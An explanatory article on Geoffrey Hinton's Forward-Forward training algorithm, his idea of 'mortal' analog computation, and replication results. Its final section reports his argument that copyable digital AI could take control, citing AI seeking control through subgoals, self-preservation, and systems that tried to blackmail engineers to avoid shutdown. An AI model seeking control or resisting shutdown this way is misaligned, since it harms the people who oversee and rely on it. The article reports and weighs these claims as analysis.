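# Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm and his forecast of "mortal" computers

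## What did Hinton forecast in December 2022?

The Forward-Forward algorithm trains artificial neural networks without backpropagation, the procedure used to train almost all such networks. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who helped develop backpropagation in the 1980s, presented it on 1 December 2022 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in New Orleans. The organisers had invited him in recognition of a 2012 paper on image recognition, written with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, which won the conference's Test of Time award in 2022, according to NeurIPS's *2022 Fact Sheet* (2022).

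In a talk in December 2022, Hinton forecast a new kind of computer that would be cheap and use very little power. Its learned knowledge would belong to one physical machine and disappear when that machine broke. He called this "mortal computation". His abstract for the talk, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2022), covers only the algorithm. The fullest account of what he told the audience is *We will see a completely new type of computer* (2022), a report by the journalist Tiernan Ray for the technology site ZDNET. Hinton made the same case, in more careful language, in a draft paper he posted at the time.

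### Weights, backpropagation and analog circuits

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and sends on a signal that depends on the sum. The weights are adjustable connection strengths that store what the network has learned. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model Hinton used as his example, has 175 billion of them. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them in small steps until the outputs are good.

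The hard part is working out which way to nudge each weight. Just after the talk, Hinton explained the standard method, backpropagation, in an interview with Radical Ventures, an investment firm in which he has a stake. A picture of a cat goes forward through the network and comes out as "dog". Backpropagation then sends error signals backward through the same connections, so that the next time the answer is "cat". The backward pass applies the chain rule of calculus. If a network computes $y = f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, the effect on $y$ of a small change in the first layer is a product of the slopes of all the layers that follow. Each slope has to be right, so backpropagation needs an exact model of how every unit responded on the way forward.

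Digital hardware provides that exactness. A digital computer stores values as binary digits and follows a list of instructions. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that an analog computer instead encodes values in the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage or a current. A voltage that is slightly too high still counts as a 1 in a digital circuit, but in an analog circuit the excess directly changes the answer. Factories cannot remove such deviations entirely, so, as *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) states, nobody can make a perfect clone of an analog device.

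Analog circuits nevertheless suit neural networks well, because their currents and voltages can carry out the multiplication and addition that a network needs. A memristor is a component with adjustable electrical resistance, so it can store a weight as its conductance (the inverse of resistance). The current through it equals the voltage across it times the conductance. When many memristors are joined to one wire, their currents add. A grid of them therefore computes the weighted sums of a whole layer in one step, in the same place where the weights are stored.

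### The case for giving up immortality

Hinton argues that for decades, the only way to make a general-purpose computer perform a task was to write a program that spelled out every step, and such a program is useless on a machine that follows it only roughly. Manufacturers therefore use energy and precision to make every copy of a chip behave identically. This separates software from hardware, since the same program or set of weights can run on any copy. Hinton calls such computation "immortal" because the knowledge outlasts any one machine. If a machine fails, its owner can load the saved program or weights onto another and run them identically.

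A machine that learns from examples does not need this guarantee, because training can search for weights that produce good outputs on its particular circuit, irregularities included. Hinton told the conference that digital computers make no use of all the "variable, stochastic, flakey, analog, unreliable properties" of their components, some of which might be useful.

Hinton expected that dropping the separation between software and hardware would make computers cheaper to manufacture and reduce their power use. If nobody needs to know exactly how each part behaves, manufacturers could make hardware to loose tolerances, or even "grow" it, without the most expensive fabrication plants. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, a long theoretical review that takes up Hinton's idea, attribute much of the wasted power to traffic between memory and processor: moving data to and from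 off-chip memory uses nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic on those data. Computing inside the memory avoids most of that traffic. This part of the power saving doesn't depend on irregular components, so engineers might get much of it without giving up the ability to copy weights.

The drawback is that weights fitted to one device's peculiarities are of little use on any other. Hinton's paper calls this kind of computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware", a definition quoted in Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024). Hinton's model here is the brain. In the Radical Ventures interview, he said that moving the connection strengths from one brain to another would achieve nothing, since what they mean depends on where the connections run and how each neuron responds. Kleiner points out that, under this definition, mortal computation may be ordinary computation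 whose details an outside programmer does not know, or it may be something that no conventional computer could carry out even in principle. Hinton's hardware forecast requires only the first kind.

Hinton still needed a way to train such a machine. Backpropagation requires an exact model of the forward pass, which isn't available for an irregular analog device. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, doesn't need that model, but it becomes slow and unstable when there are millions of weights to adjust. Hinton offered the Forward-Forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass, as a "promising candidate" for training these machines. His forecast depended on some procedure of this kind working at scale.

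Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist interviewed for TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022), objected that a learning procedure that can run on hardware whose details are unknown is itself software separate from its hardware. He thinks brains don't work that way, because genetically controlled growth puts a great deal of information into their wiring before they begin learning from experience. Hinton can grant the first point, because his claim is about the learned weights, and every machine could share the procedure for learning them. The second point is harder to reconcile with the idea of growing hardware, because a brain's wiring is the product of a long evolutionary search, and a cheaply made chip with random defects has no comparable starting point.

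### Why a copied weight fails

For example, a unit might have two inputs, both at 1 volt. Training on device A sets the first memristor's conductance to 5.0 microsiemens and the second's to 4.8. The circuit subtracts the second current from the first, a common way to represent a negative weight. The result is 5.0 − 4.8 = +0.2 microamps, and a positive result means "cat".

Someone now writes the same two settings into device B, where the first memristor conducts 10% less than its setting implies. The result becomes 4.5 − 4.8 = −0.3, and the unit outputs "not a cat". The 10% error in one component shifted the output by two and a half times its correct value because that output was a small difference between two large currents. The problem arises when components deviate independently of one another. If both memristors on device B had been 10% low, the result would have been 4.5 − 4.32 = +0.18,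 and the classification would still have been correct.

Training on device B itself solves the problem. The procedure raises the first setting until the output is right, at about 5.56, and nobody needs to know that the component is faulty. But this setting is specific to device B. On device A it would give +0.76, nearly four times the intended value.

Engineers knew this well before Hinton named it. *Precise neural network computation with imprecise analog devices* (2016) suggests reducing the training each device needs by starting from a shared, pre-trained network and then fine-tuning it. *Adaptive Learning Rule for Hardware-based Deep Neural Networks Using Electronic Synapse Devices* (2017) used simulations to compare training on the chip with transferring weights calculated elsewhere. Accuracy with transferred weights fell significantly as the variation between components grew, but the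 variation made no difference when the chip did its own learning.

Other results suggest that mortality is partly a design choice. *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (2022), a paper on optical chips, trained a network once on a model of a very faulty chip and found that the weights then worked on less faulty chips without retraining. In *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023), weights from ordinary high-precision training lost much of their accuracy on a second memristor chip, while a method that allowed for programming errors during training kept the drop in accuracy under 2% on a small image-recognition network. Designers can therefore keep weights copyable by training them to tolerate hardware flaws. Hinton instead proposed that each machine exploit its own quirks as fully as it can, and the more it does so, the less useful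 its weights are on any other machine.

### Passing knowledge on by distillation

Distillation is the remaining way to transfer what a mortal computer has learned to a successor. It trains one network to imitate another's outputs without copying its weights. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to work on model compression in 2006. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave it its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where they aimed to compress a large digital network, the teacher, into a smaller one, the student.

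The student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible answer, which carry more information than the correct label alone. A setting called the temperature, $T$, brings that information out. If the teacher's raw scores for the answers are $z_i$, the probabilities are

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the scores for a photograph are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for lorry. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 1%. At $T = 4$ they are 53%, 32% and 15%, which gives the student a clearer signal that the teacher rates this cat as fairly similar to a dog and not very similar to a lorry. The student trains at the same temperature to match these probabilities, usually with a second, smaller term in its objective that rewards the correct label.

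Only outputs pass between the two networks, so their hardware can differ. But in the abstract of a later lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process", and the contrast with instant digital copying soon became the centre of his worries about AI. In December 2022 he presented this slowness mainly as an inconvenience for the computer industry. Every mobile phone would have to begin as a "baby cell phone" and learn how to be a phone. He added that even among people working on analog computation, very few were willing to give up immortality, because they wanted their hardware to do the same thing each time.

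### The parts of the forecast

Hinton's remarks mix predictions with conditional claims and one memorable illustration. The table separates them; the wording comes from Ray's report.

| Part of the forecast | Kind of statement | Evidence that would bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| A "completely different type of computer", but "not for a few years" | Prediction | Machines of this type in ordinary use |
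| Memristors or similar parts for the weights, "trillion-way parallelism", very low power | Conditional: possible if designers give up the separation of software from hardware | Analog chips that use something like a trillion stored weights at once |
| Knowledge and hardware "inseparable" | Prediction, and the defining feature of the new machines | Learned weights that stop working well on a second device of the same make |
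| Something like GPT-3 in a toaster, for one dollar and a few watts | Illustration | A conversational model on mortal hardware at roughly that cost and power |
| Digital computers kept for jobs such as bank accounts | Prediction | The two kinds of machine in use side by side |

The only indication of time is "not for a few years", which sets an earliest date but no latest one. Neither Ray's report nor the Radical Ventures interview gives a probability for any of these statements. *Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward Algorithm Charts a New Path for Neural Networks* (2022), Synced's news account of the keynote, describes trillion-parameter networks "one day" running on a few watts. Because the forecast is so open-ended, the absence of mortal computers after four years would be only weak evidence against it.

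The toaster example is best read loosely. In the interview, its price was "a few dollars" instead of one, and the toaster started out "remarkably stupid" and improved as its owner told it about the bread, a detail that conveys individual learning better than the price does. The power figure can be taken more seriously because Hinton repeated it in the paper, where he wrote that for a trillion-parameter network on a few watts "mortal computation may be the only option". A cheap digital chip that conversed as well as GPT-3 on a few watts would match the toaster example but still count against Hinton's reasoning in the paper, since its weights could be copied as easily as any other file.

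## How does the Forward-Forward algorithm learn, and how well does it work?

The Forward-Forward algorithm trains every layer of a network to tell real data from false data. Each layer computes a single number, called goodness, from its activities. It adjusts its weights to raise goodness for positive data, such as an image with its correct label, and lower it for negative data, such as the same image with a wrong label. No layer needs error signals from later layers, which is why Hinton proposed the method for hardware that nobody can model exactly. The algorithm performs nearly as well as backpropagation on handwritten digits. The original method does much worse than backpropagation on harder tasks, and the variants that do best have dropped parts of it.

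### One training step

A unit's activity is the signal it sends on, which in most of these networks is its weighted sum, or zero if that sum is negative. For a layer with activities $a_1, \dots, a_d$, the goodness and the probability that the layer assigns to "positive" are

$$G = \sum_{j} a_j^2, \qquad p = \sigma(G - \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G-\theta)}}$$

When a layer's goodness equals the threshold $\theta$, the layer assigns equal probability to the input being positive or negative. The designer chooses the value of $\theta$. Beigzad and Verma (2026), for example, start from 2 in *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward–Forward Learning*.

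Training runs one forward pass on a positive example and one on a negative example. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write the loss that each layer minimises as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(G^+ - \theta) - \log \sigma(\theta - G^-)$$

where $G^+$ and $G^-$ are the goodness in the positive and negative passes. Differentiating gives the change to the weight between input $x_i$ and an active unit $j$, with $\eta$ as the step size:

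$$\Delta w_{ji} = +\eta\,(1 - p^+)\,2 a_j x_i \quad \text{(positive pass)}$$

$$\Delta w_{ji} = -\eta\, p^-\,2 a_j x_i \quad \text{(negative pass)}$$

The factors $(1 - p^+)$ and $p^-$ measure how wrong the layer was, so confident correct answers cause almost no change.

Take a layer with two units and $\theta = 2$. A positive example produces activities of 1.5 and 1.0, so $G = 2.25 + 1.00 = 3.25$ and $p = \sigma(1.25) = 0.78$. A negative example produces 1.2 and 0.8, so $G = 2.08$ and $p = \sigma(0.08) = 0.52$. The first probability should be near 1 and the second near 0. The second is further off, so it causes the larger correction. With a step size of 0.1 and inputs equal to 1, the weights change as follows:

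| Input is on in | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the positive pass only | +0.067 | +0.045 |
| the negative pass only | −0.125 | −0.083 |
| both passes | −0.058 | −0.039 |

The algorithm normalises these activities before the next layer receives them, keeping their proportions but removing their overall size. Otherwise, as *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) explains, the next layer could copy the activities it receives and get the right goodness without learning anything new. In the example, dividing each pair by its length (the square root of its goodness) gives 0.83 and 0.55 in both passes. The two pairs differed only in size, so the second layer can't distinguish them. If the negative activities had been 0.8 and 1.2, their goodness would still have been 2.08, but the second layer would have received 0.55 and 0.83 and could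 have distinguished them from the positive pair.

The choice of divisor matters in wide layers. Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026) show in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* that dividing a layer's activity vector by its length leaves its $d$ units with an average squared activity of only $1/d$. With 64 channels per layer, the goodness of their deeper layers fell almost to zero. Dividing by the root mean square instead keeps the average square at 1, and this fixed the problem.

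### Labels, negative examples and classification

The standard demonstration uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains that the label replaces the first ten pixels of the image, with one pixel on to mark the digit and the other nine off. A positive example has the correct label, and a negative example is the same image with a randomly chosen wrong label. Each label and each image appear about equally often in positive and negative data, so a layer can tell positive from negative examples only by detecting whether the image and label match.

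Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, and at most positions a filter would not cover a label placed in one corner. *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023) therefore spreads the label pattern across the whole image. Negative data can also be made without labels. *The Integrated Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes Hinton's method of using a mask to combine parts of different images into a hybrid, but favors wrong labels because they are easier to produce for other datasets.

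To classify an image, the user runs the trained network once with each candidate label, adds up the goodness of the layers and picks the label with the highest total, since the network has no output unit for each class. *The Trifecta* (2023) notes that Hinton got the best accuracy by leaving the first layer out of the total. Classifying a digit this way takes ten passes, and a task with a thousand classes would take a thousand. A faster option is to train an ordinary linear classifier on the network's activities, so that each image needs only one pass.

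### Why this suits unknown hardware

To update its weights, a layer needs its inputs, its activities and one bit indicating whether the current pass is positive or negative. If an unknown component distorts the signals between layers 1 and 2, layer 1 learns as before and layer 2 learns from the distorted signals. Backpropagation would need the component's derivative to train layer 1.

The update still depends on the layer's own circuit, because $2a_jx_i$ is the exact slope only if the circuit multiplies inputs by weights correctly. If a memristor conducts 10% too little, the step is about 10% too large, but it still goes in the right direction, and the error doesn't compound from layer to layer.

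Because the layers learn independently, an early layer gets no information about which features later layers could use. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a student replication at Cambridge by Scholz, Das and Yang, lists this as a limitation.

### Goodness as a likelihood ratio

Hinton chose the sum of squares without deriving it from a model of the activities. In July 2026 Giannitrapani and Frezza supplied such a derivation. It starts from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses and gives the best possible test between them. Suppose the weighted sums $z$ in a layer of $d$ units follow independent Gaussian distributions with mean zero, and that their variance is $\sigma_+^2$ for positive data and a smaller $\sigma_-^2$ for negative data. Then

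$$\log \frac{p(z \mid +)}{p(z \mid -)} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_-^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_+^2}\right)\lVert z \rVert^2 + \frac{d}{2}\log\frac{\sigma_-^2}{\sigma_+^2}$$

This formula depends on the example only through $\lVert z \rVert^2$, the sum of squares, so under these assumptions goodness is all the layer needs for its decision. Setting the expression to zero gives the best threshold. If the two-unit layer's average sums of squares were 3.25 and 2.08 for the two kinds of data, the variances would be 1.625 and 1.04 and the best threshold would be 2.58, somewhat above the 2 used earlier. Setting negative sums to zero, as real layers do, weakens the test but doesn't change its logic.

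Trained networks don't meet these conditions. When Giannitrapani and Frezza measured them, average goodness was only 1.0 to 1.2 times as high for positive as for negative data. The two kinds of data differed mainly in how the units varied together, which a sum of squares doesn't measure. They therefore tested a "whitened" goodness, $z^\top \Sigma_-^{-1} z$, where $\Sigma_-$ describes how the units vary together on negative data. Seven-layer networks trained on small colour photographs reached 39.3% accuracy with whitened goodness, 32.1% with Hinton's loss and 42.9% with backpropagation. Across two photograph collections and three depths, whitened goodness closed 16–61% of the gap between a common pairwise form of Forward-Forward and backpropagation.

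The tests were deliberately small, with 300 training images per class and ten passes through the data. Hinton's loss did slightly better in the narrowest layers. Whitening also requires each layer to estimate and invert a matrix, which would burden the cheap circuits Hinton had in mind.

### Replications on small images

Hinton reported 99.2% accuracy on MNIST. In a Cambridge replication, Scholz and colleagues reached 96.8% without the original code or settings, which Hinton had not released. Their results depended heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a popular optimiser, worked, but plain stochastic gradient descent never converged. Beigzad and Verma measured only about 92% for the baseline algorithm and 94.45% for their improved version, which is still below the Cambridge result for the unmodified algorithm. These differences suggest that the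 algorithm works on digits but needs careful tuning. That is a drawback for Hinton's purpose, since every mortal machine would have to learn on its own irregular circuit.

### The gap on harder tasks

CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, is a harder test. Wu and colleagues used it to train ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. To compare methods fairly, they attached the same kind of linear classifier to every network and blocked its error signals from reaching the layers below. They also trained language models of increasing size and measured their perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 28 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely next tokens (words or word fragments).

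| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Perplexity, 7 million parameters | Perplexity, 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 95–96% | 138 | 28 |
| Supervised local learning | 87–90% | 166 | 42 |
| Goodness-based Forward-Forward | 29–42% | 516 | 258 |

Supervised local learning also keeps error signals from passing between layers or small blocks, but it trains each one directly on the correct answer, usually through its own classifier. It trailed backpropagation by about 5–8 points on CIFAR-10. The goodness-based methods trailed by more than 50 points, and one of them, Layer Collaboration, scored as low as 29%. In language modelling, Forward-Forward's perplexity was 3.73 times backpropagation's in the smallest model and 9.19 times in the largest. By then Forward-Forward had stopped improving, with a perplexity of 256 at 51 million parameters and 258 at 124 million.

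The language result is more worrying for Hinton's forecast, because the toaster he imagined was supposed to hold a conversation. The setting was artificial, though, because the training text had only 50 million tokens, so the largest models went through it about 50 times. But all the methods had the same limited text, and backpropagation still kept improving.

The image figures probably understate what Forward-Forward can do. The ResNet runs used a single random seed. In the same paper, Hinton's original method reached 48–54% on plain convolutional networks with three to nine layers. In a separate test with three layers, it reached 73.7%, against 76.0% for backpropagation. Training length differed between the two set-ups, and a 26-point spread on such similar networks suggests that results depend heavily on the details of the set-up. Self-contrastive Forward-Forward, a variant that learns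 without labels, got 50% on Wu and colleagues' three-layer network, but its inventors reported 80.75% on their own three-layer network, according to *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026).

### Two proposed causes

To test how much of the accuracy gap with backpropagation comes from local learning, Wu and colleagues divided a 12-layer network into blocks and let gradients travel backward within a block but not between blocks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.0% with one layer per block, 67.6% with three, 76.2% with six and 78.7% when a single block covered the whole network. Ordinary backpropagation reached 85.7%. Letting gradients cross every layer therefore closed about 26 points of the 33-point gap, and the other 7 reflect the difference between training on goodness and training on the class label. This split is approximate, because larger blocks also meant fewer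 separate objectives and optimisers, and results for the single block varied by about 4 points between runs.

The first cause they propose is that layers learn from moving inputs. When layer 1 changes its weights, layer 2 suddenly receives different data, and its last update was a response to the old data. For a layer that trains alone, Wu and colleagues prove the inequality

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L} \rVert^2 \geq 2\mu\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)$$

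where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest loss available near the starting weights and $\mu$ is a positive constant. The slope can't vanish until the loss is close to that minimum, so training closes the distance at a steady percentage rate. When all layers train together, the bound on their average distance from the minimum, $V_k$ after $k$ steps, gains a second term:

$$V_k \leq \left(1 - \frac{\eta\mu}{2}\right)^k V_0 + C$$

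The first term shrinks to zero, leaving the constant $C$, which grows exponentially with how strongly each layer's output responds to changes in its input.

This theorem assumes very wide layers, bounded activities and weights that stay near their random starting values. The last assumption is doubtful in long training runs that learn useful features. The theorem also shows only that the remaining error is at most $C$, so training might do better. The supporting evidence comes from a toy problem with two artificial classes. Loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps, then its decline slowed at a level that depended on the number of layers.

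The second cause is that representations become alike. If deeper layers respond to every image with nearly the same pattern, the Forward-Forward corrections for those images also point in nearly the same direction, because each correction is the slope of goodness multiplied by a number. Under backpropagation, images of a cat and a lorry that produce the same pattern halfway through the network still get different error signals because their correct answers differ, and those signals push the patterns apart. In the 12-layer experiment, the corrections covered about 2.2 independent directions per layer under strict Forward-Forward and 31.7 under backpropagation.

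The theorem behind this explanation states that patterns converge exponentially with depth, but its assumptions already contain much of that conclusion. It assumes that the weights of successive layers are independent random draws from one distribution, although trained layers adapt to the layers before them. It also assumes that the network's patterns are already near the collapsed state and that patterns near that state keep converging. The companion result for backpropagation assumes that error signals travel back through the network in almost the same way for every input.

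Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether a lack of variety in the updates limits Forward-Forward's accuracy. They altered the updates of a three-layer network to spread evenly over the available directions, and accuracy rose from 47.4% to 57.7%. Backpropagation with the same change reached 79.0%, so the lack of variety explains only part of the gap between the two methods.

Depth does not hurt every local method. With the stronger of two training recipes on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap between backpropagation and the best supervised local method shrank from 11.3 points at 18 layers to 7.8 at 108.

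### Variants that narrow the gap

In most of the strongest variants of 2025 and 2026, every layer predicts the class directly, so training needs no negative data and classification needs no separate pass for each label. Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, split each layer's activities into patches, compute a goodness for each patch and turn the results into class scores with a fixed random matrix. Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, replace the random matrix with a trained classifier on every layer and add measures of how channels vary together. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) presents a method that learns which of a layer's channels should represent which class.

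| Variant | Best accuracy (backpropagation in brackets) | Main departure from Hinton's method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contrastive Forward-Forward | CIFAR-10: 80.75% | Learns without labels; a trained linear classifier reads the result |
| Gong and colleagues | CIFAR-10: 90.62% (91.68%); CIFAR-100: 65.42% (69.11%); ImageNet: 51.58% | Class prediction at every layer through a fixed random matrix; no negative data |
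| *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* | CIFAR-10: 89.37%; CIFAR-100: 63.52% | Learned link between channels and classes |
| Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-100: 70.80% (70.22%); Tiny-ImageNet: 50.30% (54.17%); ImageNet-100: 73.01% (87.61%) | Trained classifier on every layer; no negative data |
| Hybrid version by Jiang and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet: 54.48% (54.17%); ImageNet-100: 83.98% (87.61%) | Backpropagation inside blocks of four layers |

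Forward-Forward methods nearly match backpropagation on small images but fall further behind on larger ones. ImageNet-100 has 100 classes, like CIFAR-100, but its images are 224 × 224 pixels, and on it Jiang and colleagues' method is almost 15 points behind backpropagation without the hybrid blocks. Gong and colleagues report 51.58% on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but they used a network four times as wide as the standard design. On an identical eight-layer network, their method reached 23.04% and backpropagation reached 46.16%.

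Adding a classifier to every layer is an acceptable change for mortal hardware because error signals still stay within one layer, so training doesn't require a model of the rest of the machine. Backpropagation within blocks is less suitable because it needs accurate gradients through four consecutive layers.

The classifiers make the method less distinctive, however, because researchers were already training layers with their own classifiers in 2019, three years before Hinton's talk. In Wu and colleagues' tests on small convolutional networks, one of those earlier methods reached about 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 30 percentage points above the original Forward-Forward algorithm. The best current evidence therefore supports local learning in general more than it supports goodness, the part Hinton added.

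## Why did Hinton come to see copyable AI as dangerous?

In early 2023 Hinton concluded that digital networks may learn better than brains, largely because identical copies can pool what they learn. A few months earlier he had been ready to give up copying for cheap, low-power hardware. The technical trade-off had not changed, but he now thought copying was worth much more. He feared it could help make AI far more intelligent than people and impossible to stop.

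### The change of mind

Hinton's analog research contributed to his change of view. In Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he recalled spending his last couple of years at Google looking for a way to run large language models on analog hardware, so that they would use about 30 watts, like a brain, instead of something like a megawatt. He never got it to work, but the attempt made him appreciate digital computation.

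He had also assumed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter. In a 2026 interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he said he suddenly realised that digital systems already had something "much better than our brains". In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he dated his alarm to the beginning of 2023. Until then, he says in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he had expected superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at almost everything) to be a long way off.

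Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023. In a later interview for the University of Edinburgh, he said he left because of his age and used the occasion to warn about AI. Two lecture abstracts from 2023 show his new argument developing at the time. The first, in the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), announced a talk in Cambridge on 25 May. Hinton reused most of its wording for a lecture at MIT that November, but removed a promise to describe a learning algorithm for analog hardware and added a warning about AI taking control.

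### The argument

Put together, the two abstracts give this argument:

1. Many identical copies of a digital network can study different data and average their weight changes, so each copy benefits from what all of them saw.
2. Analog machines and people can't do this, because their weights suit only one device or brain, so they have to teach by imitation, which is slow.
3. Digital hardware can use backpropagation, which scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.
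4. Large digital systems are therefore probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people.
5. If such a system ever wanted to take control, people probably couldn't stop it.

The last step appears only in the MIT abstract.

Hinton supported the claim about backpropagation in a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), by saying that a model with about a trillion connections knows thousands of times more than a person with 100 trillion. He infers that digital training packs knowledge into connections more efficiently. But such a model was also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the learning procedure.

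### How copies pool what they learn

Suppose $N$ copies start with the same weights $w$. Copy $i$ uses its own batch of data to compute $g_i$, the slope of its error with respect to the weights. Every copy then makes the same change:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the batches are equally large, the average of the slopes is the slope of the average error. The copies therefore take exactly the step that one machine would take after reading all $N$ batches itself. A thousand copies can get through a thousand batches in roughly the time one copy needs for one, plus the time for communication. They don't extract more from each batch.

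Averaging works only if every copy uses its weights the same way. In the earlier example of two memristor devices, the right setting for one component was 5.0 on device A and about 5.56 on device B. The average, 5.28, raises the output on device A from +0.2 to +0.48 and produces −0.05 on device B, which is the wrong answer.

The average also dilutes rare experiences. In the Bartlett interview, Hinton gives the example of a connection whose strength rises from 2.4 to 2.5. If one copy in a thousand computes that increase and the others compute no change, the average moves the connection to only 2.4001. Developers can compensate with larger steps, but steps that are too large make training unstable. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes him as telling a conference in May 2023 that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". The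 copies do all end up with the same weights, but something only one copy saw may hardly affect those weights.

This kind of pooling happens mainly during training. The chatbots in general use in late 2026 normally run with fixed weights, so what one copy picks up in a conversation doesn't reach the copies serving other people. Part of the reason, Hinton told Sana, is that computers gain efficiency by processing many cases together, which they couldn't do if the weights changed with each input. Developers can pool experience later by training a new version on records of use. Agents can also leave notes for one another, but then they are communicating through language, which Hinton considers slow.

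### A sentence against a trillion weights

Hinton told Bartlett that a sentence contains perhaps 100 bits of information and that people exchange about 10 bits a second. Digital copies, he said at a conference reported in Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*, can share "a trillion bits every time they update". That is roughly one bit for each weight in a network with a trillion weights. By this measure, one update is worth

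$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{2}\ \text{bits per sentence}} = 10^{10}\ \text{sentences}$$

At 10 bits a second, a person would need about 3,200 years to pass on as much.

But machines can transmit far more bits than they have learned. Suppose one copy reads a 1,000-word page. If a 20-word sentence carries 100 bits, the page carries about 5,000. The other copies have the same weights and learning rule, so they could compute the same update from the page. The trillion bits transmitted therefore contain at most about 5,000 bits of new information.

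Training updates usually draw on much more text than that. An update based on ten million words could contain up to 50 million bits of new information, as much as 500,000 sentences. This is still a huge advantage over a teacher talking to a student, but it is only 1/20,000 of what Hinton's figures imply.

Bits are also a poor measure of usefulness, because they measure how unpredictable a message is. Hinton points out that a listener learns more from "fish and cucumber" than from "fish and chips", since the ending is a surprise. But a short warning that a bridge has closed may matter much more than "fish and cucumber" even if it contains fewer bits.

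### Huszár's two objections

In his May 2023 essay *Mortal Komputation*, Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, criticised Hinton's argument. He wrote that copying multiplies only what each copy can learn from an experience. If a network learns little from each example, a thousand copies still need a great many examples between them. The averaging formula supports his objection.

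Later progress has made this less limiting in practice, at least where machines can generate their own experience. Developers now train models on large numbers of the models' own attempts at mathematical and programming problems, using software to check the answers. When talking to Sana, Hinton had recommended a similar approach, citing AlphaGo, a program that surpassed human play at the board game Go partly by playing against itself. With so much practice available, even inefficient learning can produce a very capable system. The objection still applies where experience is scarce or slow to collect, as in a five-year medical trial, which a thousand copies of a model couldn't finish sooner.

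Huszár also argued that a good learning method for analog hardware may exist even though no one has found it. Hinton's wording, "any procedure yet found", allows for this, and the brain suggests that such a method is possible. Hinton told Sana that he thinks the brain obtains gradients, the slopes that show which way to change each connection, but that how it does so is still a "big open question".

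Research since then hasn't settled the matter. Local learning methods have come close to backpropagation on small images, but the Forward-Forward algorithm falls further behind as language models grow. Hinton expects AI assistants to make AI research much more efficient. That could include the search for analog learning methods, which may eventually help Huszár's case. But a better method would weaken only the claim about backpropagation, because analog machines would still be unable to average their weights.

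### From faster learning to danger

Hinton's argument that copyable AI is dangerous depends on a premise about the AI's goals, because a system that learns faster than people isn't necessarily a threat to them. He states this premise as a condition in the MIT abstract: "if a digital super-intelligence ever wanted to take control".

In the May 2023 talk that Brown reported, Hinton had given a reason to expect this. AI has no inborn drives such as hunger, but people will let it create its own subgoals, intermediate aims that help it reach its goal. Hinton thinks it will quickly realise that more control helps with other goals. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of a later discussion, he also expects AI to develop self-preservation. He pointed to systems that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down.

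This premise doesn't depend on copying, because a single analog machine with the same intelligence and subgoals would have the same reason to seek control. Hinton also doesn't treat every difference from people as a danger. In the MIT abstract, he suggests that digital intelligences should be less susceptible to religion and wars because they are immortal and did not evolve. He told the University of Toronto that people might manage to keep smarter systems benevolent, but that they might not.

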